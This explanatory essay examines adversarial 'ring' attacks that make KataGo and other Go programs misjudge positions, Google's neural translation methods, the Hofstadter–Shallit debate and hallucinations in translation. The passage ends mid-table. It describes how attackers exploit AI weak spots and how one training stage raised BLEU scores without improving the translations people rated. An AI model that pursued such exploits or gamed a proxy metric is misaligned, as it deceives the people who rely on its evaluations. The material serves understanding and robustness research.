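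There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions in which changing a stone or two broke the ring in one of them. The change did not affect any group's liberties, which groups were alive or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently. In one layer of the network, two or three of the 256 channels (each a set of numbers covering the whole board) responded strongly to the change. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. A similar change had no such effect when the ring was already broken.

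These tests don't show that the network counts liberties twice. KataGo's developers had already added liberty counts to the network's input because of earlier mistakes with large groups, so a simple counting error can't fully explain the problem. The network might instead overestimate how easily a ring can escape or make eyes. The positions Wu chose for training covered both possibilities. They included rings with different numbers of liberties and rings with eyes that only looked false. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it, but in a ring those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring.

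Another suggested cause was that a convolutional network learns a rule for judging groups that works locally but fails on larger groups. The vision transformer program had the same weakness, which is strong evidence that convolution is not the essential cause. It even misjudged a ring on a small 11 by 11 board. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

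They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If both copies of a program treat rings as safe, neither will try to capture one. The rings then survive, which reinforces the mistake. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a game about collecting coins. A program trained by self-play relied on both players moving around each other clockwise. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that exploited this assumption.

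Still, the argument that self-play explains the weakness in Go rests mostly on ruling out other causes. All the Go programs tested learned through self-play, or probably did, so the tests included no strong program trained another way for comparison. The rarity of rings in self-play also can't fully explain the weakness, because versions of KataGo that had trained on many rings still misjudged slightly different ones. Part of the problem must be how the networks generalise from the examples they have.

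### Did KataGo ever understand capture?

KataGo seems to understand capture, one of the most basic rules of Go, although these results could suggest that it had only memorised patterns that usually work. It could not beat professionals without judging accurately, in game after game, which groups will live or die. Its mistake with rings disappears when a single stone breaks the ring, although the capture works exactly as before. When search reaches the capture, KataGo recognises that it has lost the stones.

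There is good evidence for a narrower version of this reading. A person who learns that any group without liberties comes off the board can apply the rule to a shape they have never seen. KataGo's network has learned something that agrees with this rule on nearly every group that occurs in normal play, but not on groups that form a ring. This works until an exception comes up, as does dividing by four to find leap years, but nobody can list all of KataGo's exceptions in advance.

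### Would a frozen human lose too?

Another reading is that the contest was unfair, because the adversary played about a million games against an opponent that could not learn from them. No human player is perfect, and none has ever faced an opponent with that much practice against an unchanging copy of them. A professional who could not learn from the games might well lose too.

That is probably true, so it is no surprise that *some* strategy beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. But this doesn't explain why the weak spot is so elementary. We would expect an opponent trained against a frozen professional to win through positions that other strong players also find difficult. KataGo loses to a program that novices can beat, which uses a trap that a novice could avoid. Nobody can run the experiment on a person, so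 this expectation remains untested.

The reading also doesn't explain Pelrine's wins. He needed only the idea of the ring, not a million games against each program, and the idea worked against programs whose weights differed from those of the program the adversary had trained against. A professional would also probably learn from the first defeat, whereas a released program's weights normally don't change in ordinary use.

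### "Superhuman" and the worst case

A post on the forum LessWrong argued in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in their title. The disagreement is largely about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman if that means beating the best people in ordinary play, but not if it means that no person can beat it.

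Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. Suppose an observer who knows everything about a game can have a person of ordinary skill choose any of the program's moves, without telling the person what will happen later. If that person would reliably and deliberately do much better than the program, the program is not human-robust. None of the programs they tested passed, because an amateur could avoid the traps practically every time.

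For safety, the practical consequence is that a high average does not limit how bad the worst case can be. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of ordinary games against some group of players but only 3% of games in which the opponent uses the ring. If q is the share of games with the ring, then

average win rate = (1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.03

If one game in 100,000 involves the ring, the average win rate still rounds to 99.0%, and a test of a thousand games would almost certainly miss the problem. But q depends on the opponent, and one who knows the trap can use it in every game, which lowers the win rate to 3%.

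KataGo's history fits this arithmetic. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program for about three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Some developers knew that Go programs could misjudge rings, but not that an opponent could reliably create such positions. The researchers acknowledge that Go may be an unusual case, and similar attacks on other systems might be harder. But Go could also be easier to defend than most real tasks, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs are so much stronger than people.

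Deliberate attacks are a better test than ordinary games, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety. In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Those versions looked much safer than the others until the ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, beat all of them, even at high visit counts.

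## Google Translate from 2016: translating by predicting the next piece of text

Google Translate learned from translations that people had already made, since a translation has no final result to learn from, as a game of Go does. Before 2016 it used phrase-based translation. The program split a sentence into short runs of words and found likely translations for each in a table compiled from translated documents. It then picked the combination that scored best, partly based on how closely it resembled ordinary text in the target language. The phrases were often right, but the whole sentence could be ungrammatical because the program was poor at making distant words fit together.

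*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the replacement. In neural machine translation, a network processes the whole source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. Each piece is a prediction of what a human translator would have written next, given the source and the translation so far.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A network can only output symbols from a fixed list, and no list could hold every name and rare word. Google's system therefore used a list of 32,000 word pieces. Common words are single pieces, and rare words are split into several. In one headline, "seat" and "orders" stay whole, but "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". The program that builds the list tries to choose pieces that split the training text into as few parts as possible. Both languages share one list, which makes it easier for the network to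 copy a name or number unchanged.

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each piece. Its eight layers process the pieces in order and carry a memory forward from each piece to the next. The first layer reads the sentence in both directions, so a word's vector can depend on the words after it as well as those before it. "Bank" can therefore have different vectors in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans.

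The decoder, which also has eight layers, produces the translation. Before each new piece, a small network called the attention module gives every source piece t a score s(t) and converts the scores into shares:

p(t) = e^s(t) / Σ e^s

a = Σ p(t) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the encoder's vector for source piece t, and a is the weighted mixture that goes to the decoder. The shares p(t) add up to 1. For example, if one of four source pieces has a score of 3 and the others have 0, that piece gets 87% of the attention and the others get about 4% each.

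The decoder combines this mixture with its record of the translation so far, and outputs a probability for every piece on the list and for a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

P(translation) = P(first piece) × P(second piece, given the first) × …

Training adjusts the weights to make the human translations in the data more probable. The public English–French set contains 36 million sentence pairs, and Google's own collections are 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. During training, the decoder always continues from the correct human text, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when translating new text. Wu and colleagues count this as a weakness of the method.

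### Choosing a whole sentence

Google's system uses beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once, typically 8 to 12. It extends each one with likely next pieces and keeps only the best results. A program that always took the most probable next piece could start well but end up with a poor sentence.

Suppose the source sentence is "The black cat sleeps" and each word is one piece. "Le chat noir dort" is a correct French translation, and "Le chat dort" leaves out "black". The probabilities below are invented.

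| Next piece | "Le chat noir dort" | "Le chat dort" |
|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| chat | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| noir | 0.4 | not used |
| dort | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| End of sentence | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.233 | 0.288 |

After "Le chat", the likeliest piece is "dort", so a program without beam search would lose the cat's colour at once. Beam search keeps both versions, but if it ranked them by probability alone it would still choose the incomplete one. Each extra piece multiplies the total by a number below 1, which favours short translations. Wu and colleagues therefore added a correction for length and another for coverage, meaning how much of the source the translation has dealt with:

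score = ln P / L + C

L = ((5 + length) / 6)^0.2

C = 0.2 × Σ ln(min(attention received, 1))

The sum in C covers the source words, and the attention a word received is the total of its shares over all the steps. A word whose total is at least 1 adds no penalty. Suppose "black" received only 0.2 during the shorter translation and every other word reached 1 in both translations. Counting the end marker, the longer translation has length 5 and the shorter has length 4.

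| | "Le chat noir dort" | "Le chat dort" |
|---|---|---|
| ln P | −1.456 | −1.245 |
| After dividing by L | −1.314 | −1.148 |
| Coverage term C | 0 | −0.322 |
| Final score | −1.314 | −1.470 |

The complete translation now scores higher. The length correction narrows the gap slightly, and the coverage term reverses the order. But the coverage term depends only on where the network's attention went. If the network had attended fully to "black" and then produced "blanc" (white), the term would also have been zero.

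AlphaGo's search also extended promising lines, but its playouts reached the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. Beam search ranks translations by the network's probabilities and attention, with no outside check, so keeping more candidates can't correct an error that the network rates as likely.

### How close it came to human translations

Google tested the system on six language directions, with 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each. Raters fluent in both languages saw translations from the old phrase-based system, the new system and a person side by side. They scored each translation from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

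| Direction | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |

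Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as a 60% reduction in translation errors, although nobody counted errors. The percentages in the last column are the neural system's gain divided by the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translators. From English to Spanish, for example, the gain was 0.543 points out of a possible 0.619.

The improvement is large and appears in every direction, but the test was easy. The sentences were fairly simple and came without their surrounding text, and Wu and colleagues left harder passages and longer inputs for later work. They also noticed that raters didn't always fully understand the sentences, which may be one reason even the human translations scored only about 5.

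A separate test on English–French news sentences shows how the new system's errors could differ from the old one's. One source sentence reported that recent events had unnerved foreign investors. The neural system translated "unnerved" as "attiré" (attracted), which produced fluent French with nearly the opposite meaning. Raters gave this translation a 2 and the phrase-based one a 5. In another sentence, the neural system translated "dog walker" as "dog sled".

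### A higher score without a better translation

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, called the reference. It counts matching sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. The corrections for length and coverage raised BLEU on one set of English–French sentences from 30.3 to 31.4.

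Ordinary training makes the reference translation more probable but does not directly optimize BLEU, so Wu and colleagues tried adding a second stage that used reinforcement learning to do this. BLEU is meant for large collections of text, so they scored single sentences with a similar measure. They took all the sequences of one to four pieces in the output and the reference, then calculated the share of the output's sequences that matched the reference and the share of the reference's sequences that matched the output. The lower share was the score. For each source sentence, the program sampled 15 translations and made those with above-average scores more likely.

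If the reference is "Le chat noir dort", the output "Le chat noir sommeille" contains ten such sequences, six of which match, so it scores 0.6. This output means that the black cat is dozing, which is nearly right. "Le chat noir mord" also scores 0.6, but it means that the black cat bites.

As intended, the second stage raised the BLEU score for English to French, from 40.35 to 41.16 with the outputs of eight networks combined. But the average rating people gave the translations went from 4.46 to 4.44, compared with 4.82 for the human translations.

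A difference of 0.02 on 500 sentences is too small to show that the translations got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. Their results don't show which explanation is right. The phrase-based system was well behind on both measures, with a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so the results don't show that BLEU is useless. Google left the second stage out of its tests on production data because it might have improved only the BLEU score.

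AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win, and they could train it directly for that. Nobody has a formula for a good translation, so training has to use a substitute, such as resemblance to past translations. This works well while the system is poor, but it may be a less informative measure of quality once most of the outputs are reasonable.

### Translating between pairs it had never seen

The first neural systems used a separate network for each language pair and direction. Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, so covering every combination would have taken about 10,000 networks. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several pairs at once. They kept the design of the single-pair networks and added a marker to the start of each source sentence to specify the target language. Google was already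 using such networks in its public service when the paper appeared.

These networks could also translate between language pairs they had not been trained on. Researchers trained one network on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish sentence pairs but no Portuguese–Spanish pairs, and it could still translate Portuguese into Spanish.

| Method for Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, by way of English | 28.99 |
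| Neural, by way of English | 30.91 |
| Neural, trained on this pair | 31.50 |
| Multilingual, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Multilingual, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| The same network after a little training on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.77 |

A score of 24.75 is far above what a network with no link between the two languages could reach, but the older method of translating into English first and then into Spanish did better. The difference was greater for less closely related languages. From Spanish to Japanese, direct translation scored 9.14, while translation through English scored 18.00.

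A person who had learned Portuguese and Spanish through English could do something similar, probably because both languages would lead to the same ideas. Johnson and colleagues looked for a similar overlap between languages in the network. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had a network translate each version into the other two languages. The network had trained on English with Japanese and English with Korean, but never Japanese with Korean. At every step, the researchers recorded the mixture of source vectors that attention sent to the decoder. This gave them 9,978 vectors, which they reduced to points in three dimensions.

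Translations of the same sentence mostly clustered together, whatever the languages. For example, one cluster held every version of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere. Other networks separated sentences by meaning less cleanly. Many of the Portuguese-to-Spanish translations lay in a separate region from translations in the directions used in training, and these tended to have lower BLEU scores. The farther a translation's vectors lay from those of the same sentence in a trained direction, the worse the translation tended to be, with a moderate correlation of −0.42.

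This is good evidence that the network represents some of what sentences share across languages, but it doesn't show how rich that shared part is. Sentences about the stratosphere could cluster because the network links the words for "stratosphere" in all three languages, without representing anything about the atmosphere. The researchers also didn't alter the vectors to see how the translation changed. Jenner and colleagues later did this kind of test on Leela's chess network.

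Johnson and colleagues also gave a network a sentence that began in Japanese and ended in Korean. It produced a correct English sentence about being a student of Tokyo University, although its training data contained no mixed sentences. With other mixed inputs, it sometimes copied part of the source instead of translating it.

### Changes to the service after 2016

Google gradually replaced the 2016 design. By 2020, the encoder was a transformer, the type of network used in Leela and in large language models, but the decoder was still a recurrent network, an older type that was faster. In 2022 Google added 24 languages using a method that can learn to translate a language from untranslated text in that language and translations between other languages. It added 110 more in 2024 with the help of PaLM 2, one of its large language models. In 2025 it began to bring its general model Gemini into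 Google Translate, which until then had still been mainly a system built for one kind of task.

### Compared with a human translator

The 2016 system was trained only to match past translations. It couldn't consider who would read a translation and decide that a leaflet for patients needs simpler words than the medical article it is based on. It might use simpler words if the translators in its training data had done so, but it wouldn't choose them to help patients understand.

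Reading the public English–French set at one sentence pair every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take a person about 17 years. Human translators learn from far less text, but they learn words along with the things and people the words refer to. A translator who reads about a black cat asleep on a roof can picture it, and will notice if the next sentence has the cat under a table. The 2016 system had no such picture to check against because it worked only with vectors computed from text.

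Google Translate's method for choosing each piece of text was also much more uniform than a human translator's. Beam search can't go back and change a word in a candidate translation it has kept, as a human translator can. Google Translate is much faster, though. *The Soggy Soup Maid*, from Teach You Backwards, reports that its author spent eight hours translating seven paragraphs, while Google Translate took about fifteen seconds.

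A translator can look up an unfamiliar phrase. Hofstadter (2018), in *South Study Walking*, describes translating a passage from a memoir by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang. He got stuck on a phrase whose five characters literally read "south book room go walk". After a web search and some slow reading in Chinese, he learned that it was a Qing dynasty term for a scholar who helped the emperor draft official statements. He translated it as "South Study special aide". Google Translate gave "South study walking". Word pieces let the network produce output for any input, but the system had no step for consulting a reference book.

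The network did compute signs of uncertainty, since every piece had a probability. But the person using the service saw only the winning sentence.

### Hofstadter's objection

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) Hofstadter argues that this method is decoding without understanding.

Hofstadter traces the idea to the mathematician Warren Weaver, who wrote in 1947 that he looked at a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols". Hofstadter argues that neural networks relate words only to other words, not to ideas, so more data will not solve the problem. He says that when he translates, he first lets the text call up scenes and memories, and only then looks for words in the other language.

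One of his tests describes a couple's house in which everything comes in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. This is awkward to translate into French because the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Google Translate gave "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't distinguish his car from hers. A French speaker could write "sa voiture à lui et sa voiture à elle", adding words for "of him" and "of her". The system also translated "hers", which refers to a single library, as the plural "les siennes".

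"Sa voiture" correctly translates both "his car" and "her car", so the failure appears only when a sentence contrasts the two. Hofstadter takes this as a sign that the system has no knowledge of couples or their possessions. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), he gives another example, in which Google's English translation said that a maid who brought in the soup "entered the soup". He warns of the Eliza effect, people's tendency to assume that there is thought behind fluent words. The effect is named after ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist.

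Hofstadter's examples are strong evidence that the system failed to use knowledge that almost any reader has, but weaker evidence about what the network contained. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, a wrong output doesn't prove that the right information was missing. He also designed the test to expose a weakness, and calls it a trap in the passage quoted in New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018). Such a test can show that a kind of error exists, but Google's random samples are a better guide to how well the system translated ordinary sentences.

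### Flight without flapping

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied within days in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018). He agrees that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators and that it lacked their knowledge of the world. But he rejects the complaint that it processes text instead of reading it, which he compares to saying that an aeroplane can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He thinks Google Translate should be judged by the quality of its translations.

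Shallit also doubts that Hofstadter's account of how he translates shows what translation requires. He compares it to a Go champion's explanation of how he prepares for a match, given shortly before he loses to AlphaGo. Shallit points out that he can translate a passage about war without having been in one. He sees no good reason why excellent translations should require human experience if a machine can produce mediocre ones without it.

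The comparison with flight is a good reply to any claim that only the human method can succeed. Hofstadter's claim is a little different, because he accepts that machines could one day translate very well but thinks they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like ours. Shallit is right that this is an assertion, but Shallit's example doesn't refute it, because someone who has never been to war still knows fear and loss from other experiences.

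People can also tell more easily whether an aeroplane flies than whether a translation is accurate. Someone who can't read the source may not notice that "unnerved" has become "attracted", so they need to know where the method is likely to fail, even if only the quality of the result matters in the end.

### The value of a rough translation

Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, translated Yang Jiang's passage himself before looking at Hofstadter's version. In *Don't blame Google Translate* (Language Log, 2018), he translates the puzzling phrase as "the emperor's literary aide". He finds plenty wrong with Google's output but defends the tool's purpose. He argues that it gives people the gist of texts in languages they don't know, and that nobody sensible expects it to equal a skilled translator.

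The passage only partly supports him. From Google's version, a reader could gather that a man had joined a committee translating Mao's works and that a friend came by rickshaw to congratulate him. But it described the man as a graduate student, when he was supervising graduate students. It also treated part of his name, Zhongshu, as the word for "book". A commenter on the post described a worse result with a restaurant review in Taiwan. He couldn't tell from the translation whether the reviewer recommended the place.

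Another commenter, a doctoral student in language processing, objected that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors were guesswork, since Hofstadter had not examined what the network computed. The student also cited the research by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that Google's developers were trying to capture the meaning of whole sentences.

That research is the best reply to the claim that the network only related words to words. The network could not have translated from Portuguese to Spanish without some representation that linked the two through English, and in the clearest cases sentences clustered by meaning across three languages. But a network could do all this and still lack the common knowledge that explains why a couple would own "his" and "her" towels. The evidence counts against the strongest version of Hofstadter's claim, that there was nothing beneath the surface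 of the words, but it does not count against his point about common knowledge.

### Hofstadter in 2023

Google has since replaced the system that produced these translations, so they are evidence about machine translation in early 2018 rather than the service people use in 2026. Hofstadter's views have also changed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) collects his remarks from an interview that June, after large language models had done much that he had not expected.

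The next month he published an essay on learning foreign languages, which Language Log's *Is there no / any longer a reason / need to learn a foreign language?* quotes at length. He wrote that translation programs still often blundered badly, but he now complained mainly about their "slick but soulless text". In the comments, Mair tried Google Translate on two quotations from Goethe. It turned a prose sentence about foreign languages into English that Mair said he could not have improved, but it translated a four-line verse as "Who is not of three thousand years / know how to account".

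## Neural translations that have little to do with the source text

In July 2018, news sites reported that Google Translate was turning nonsense into religious prose. According to the technology site Motherboard, typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message that the Doomsday Clock stood at "three minutes at twelve" and that the return of Jesus was approaching. Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced references to the sons of Gershon and to cubits, a unit of length used in the Bible. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, covered the story for Fortune on 21 July. People had already been entering nonsense for some weeks, since Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) was drawing comments in early June.

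Some users blamed demons, and others suspected that the text came from private messages. A Google spokesperson denied that it did and told Motherboard that nonsense input had produced nonsense output. Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, explained that nearly all the examples a network learns from look like human language, so it produces something that looks like language even when the input means nothing. Sean Colbath, a scientist at BBN Technologies, said the strangest results came from Maori, Somali and Hawaiian, which have relatively few translated texts. The Bible exists in many such languages, so Google may have trained on it.

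Some evidence supports Colbath's suggestion. Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits, and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon. But Google declined to say whether its training data included religious texts, and the Bible can't be the only source of the Maori output, because the Doomsday Clock dates from 1947.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination in translation is output, often fluent, that has little or no connection to the source text. The table compares it with other errors, using a German sentence that says bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The first three outputs are made-up examples, and the last is a real one from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022).

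| Error | Output |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Bus and underground tickets are too cheap, especially in Stockholm. |
| Omission | Bus and underground tickets are too expensive. |
| Addition | Bus and underground tickets are too expensive for students, especially in Stockholm. |
| Hallucination | The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. |

Guerreiro and colleagues call the hotel sentence strongly detached because it keeps only "Stockholm" from the source. A fully detached translation keeps nothing. In one example, a sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Their categories also include oscillatory output, which repeats itself, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

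An ordinary mistranslation can do more harm than a hallucination, because a reader might be less likely to notice "attracted" in place of "unnerved" than a hotel in a sentence about bus fares. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Some include any unfaithful addition, while others require most of the output to be unrelated to the source.

### How a weak source signal becomes fluent text

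A translation network's decoder bases each piece on both the source and the translation so far. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

P(next | source, text so far) = P(next | text so far) × F

F = P(source | text so far and next) / P(source | text so far)

The first factor depends only on the target language. The second, F, measures how much better the source fits the translation once the new piece is added. The network doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows what good predictions should look like. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the translation of the Stockholm sentence so far is "The".

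| Next piece | Probability from the English alone | F, clear source | Probability, clear source | F, unreadable source | Probability, unreadable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tickets | 0.001 | 600 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.001 |
| hotel | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.1 |

With a clear source, "tickets" is 3,000 times as likely as "hotel". If the network can't get any information from the source, F is 1 for every piece. "Hotel" then becomes 100 times as likely as "tickets", because more English sentences in the training data begin that way.

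Once the translation contains "hotel", the words "located" and "centre" become more likely, and the sentence continues like many other descriptions of hotels. The decoder has difficulty recovering because it was not trained to do so.

This explains the output from "dog" repeated 19 times, which contains no message. The Stockholm sentence is different, because anyone who knows German can read it. It has a singular verb where the grammar requires a plural, but nobody has shown that this error caused the hallucination. A network may fail to extract the message from a readable sentence because of a rare word, an odd spelling or an unfamiliar subject.

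### Small changes to the input

Adding one word to a sentence can be enough to make a neural translation system produce something unrelated to it. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, cited by later researchers as Lee and colleagues) described a way to search for such cases. According to *Hallucination*, a blog post that summarises this research, the researchers used a smaller network of the same general design as Google's 2016 system to translate German into English. They kept the sentences it translated reasonably well, then inserted a single word, part of a word or punctuation mark at the beginning, middle or end. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with a correct one.

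According to the blog post, the researchers could make the network hallucinate on 73% of the sentences when it always chose the most likely next piece of text, and on 48% when it used beam search. A small transformer hallucinated on 15%. These figures measure the share of sentences for which a deliberate search could trigger a hallucination, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary typing error causes one.

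Random errors seem to cause hallucinations much less often. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) started with 50,000 English sentences and a transformer that translated into Chinese. They misspelled words at random and got 623 clear hallucinations. In one example, the source began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", and the Chinese output was about administrators' right to delete comments. An English speaker can easily read the misspelled version, and the network translated the correctly spelled one well.

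*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test on 200 sentences that a network had translated correctly. Inserting a symbol for an unknown word greatly lowered the quality of the translations, especially near the start of the sentence. Inserting a common Romanian word in the same positions was less likely to cause hallucinations.

Agarwal and colleagues found that adding altered sentences to the training data significantly reduced hallucinations. But according to the blog post, this protected best against the kinds of insertion used in training. Similarly, KataGo learned to defend against the particular rings it had trained on.

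Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for causes of hallucinations in the training data. They found that small changes to a sentence were more likely to cause a hallucination if the network had memorised the sentence. A sentence counts as memorised if the network translates it much better when trained with it than when trained without it.

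Neural networks can also hallucinate because programs that collect training translations from the web sometimes pair a sentence with text that doesn't translate it. Raunak and colleagues imitated this by adding 21,000 false pairs to 160,000 genuine ones. In one version, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 unrelated source sentences, and the trained network often hallucinated when tested on the source sentences from those pairs. In another, they paired each of 21 source sentences with 1,000 unrelated translations, and the network often produced repetitive loops. *Hallucination* reports that neither change had much effect on the BLEU score for an ordinary test set. A developer who looked only at the average score could miss the problem.

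### Which source words the network uses

Xu and colleagues found that networks relied slightly more on the source text when they hallucinated than when they translated normally. Their method works backwards from each piece of output and divides the credit for it among the source words and the earlier words of the translation, in shares that always add up to 1. The source's share was about 0.1 higher in hallucinations, but it should have been lower if the simplest explanation were right and the networks had stopped using the source.

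The difference lay in how the credit was spread. In hallucinations, a few source words, usually near the beginning, received most of it, and the distribution hardly changed from one output word to the next. The researchers measured this stability with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and lower when they differ. Suppose a source has four words. In a normal translation, the credit might be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at one step, then 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 at the next, as the network moves on to the second word. The similarity is

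(0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01) / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.31

If the credit stays on the first word, the similarity is 1. Human translators also keep moving their eyes through the source as they translate, although eye movements and credit in a network are only loosely comparable.

These results refine the weak-signal account. The source still affects a hallucinated translation, but the network appears to use only a small part of it. The hotel sentence would fit this description if its translation were traced to the word "Stockholm", but no one has reported that analysis. The method can't show whether the fixed pattern causes hallucinations or merely accompanies them.

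### Do the network's own probabilities reveal the failure?

The decoder calculates a probability for every piece, so low probabilities might serve as a warning, but the evidence is mixed. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this in 2022 on unaltered sentences. They trained a German-to-English transformer on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs and used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They used several detection methods to pick out suspicious translations and had professional translators examine 3,415.

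Of the 3,415 translations they examined, the translators judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to have other errors and 294 to be hallucinations. The 9% share of hallucinations reflects how the researchers chose the sample. The 294 known cases are about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, which is a minimum because the translators examined only a small part of the output.

The best detector that didn't need a correct translation for comparison was the network's own average log probability:

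average = (1 / L) × Σ ln p

Here L is the number of pieces in the translation and p is the probability of each piece. This score did about as well as COMET, a trained scoring program that compares the output with a human translation. A version called COMET-QE, which uses only the source and the output, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. Another method flagged translations where most of the attention went to the marker that ends the source sentence. Nearly all of these translations were correct, although researchers had long associated this pattern with hallucination.

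Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They collected 423 German-to-English and 408 English-to-Chinese translations, including 300 hallucinations in all. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one.

| Detector | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of credit among source words | 91.4% | 96.5% |
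| COMET-QE | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Similarity of meaning between source and output (LASER) | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| Network's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| Random guess | 50.2% | 48.0% |

In German to English, the network tended to give its hallucinations higher probabilities than its other translations.

The hotel sentence shows how both results can be right. Suppose the nine pieces of "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Their average log probability is −0.78. A correct translation of an everyday sentence, with a typical probability of 0.7 per piece, would average −0.36, so the hallucination would score clearly lower. But a correct translation of a legal text full of rare terms, with a typical probability of 0.4 per piece, would average −0.92 and score lower than the hallucination.

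Guerreiro and colleagues tested their network on the same kind of text it had trained on. Xu and colleagues used German sentences from European Union legislation, which was unfamiliar to their network, and deliberately included many poor translations. Their inspection of the translations supports this explanation, because correct translations with rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made mostly of common words could have high ones. A low probability is therefore a useful warning on familiar text, but it can fail on unfamiliar text, where users most need a warning.

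Even on familiar text, the warning produces false alarms. Guerreiro and colleagues examined 200 translations flagged for low probability and found that a third were correct. For each one, they generated ten alternatives with random parts of the network switched off and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. In most cases the network could translate the sentence but had gone wrong while generating the first translation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. They also seem to be the most closely linked to the training data, since many contained long strings of words that occurred often there.

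Detection is harder in practice because hallucinations are rare. Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 ordinary news sentences and flagged a translation only when two detectors agreed. The best pair of detectors flagged nine translations, eight of which were hallucinations. Nobody checked all 10,000 translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

### Languages with little translated text

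German, Chinese and English have plenty of translated text. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested networks that each cover 100 languages. The researchers had the networks translate Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, and counted hallucinations with automatic detectors. The table groups the 64 directions by how much translated text exists for the language other than English, and gives each group's average hallucination rate, with the median in brackets.

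| Network | Little text | Moderate amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million weights | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% (0.05%) | 0.03% (0%) |
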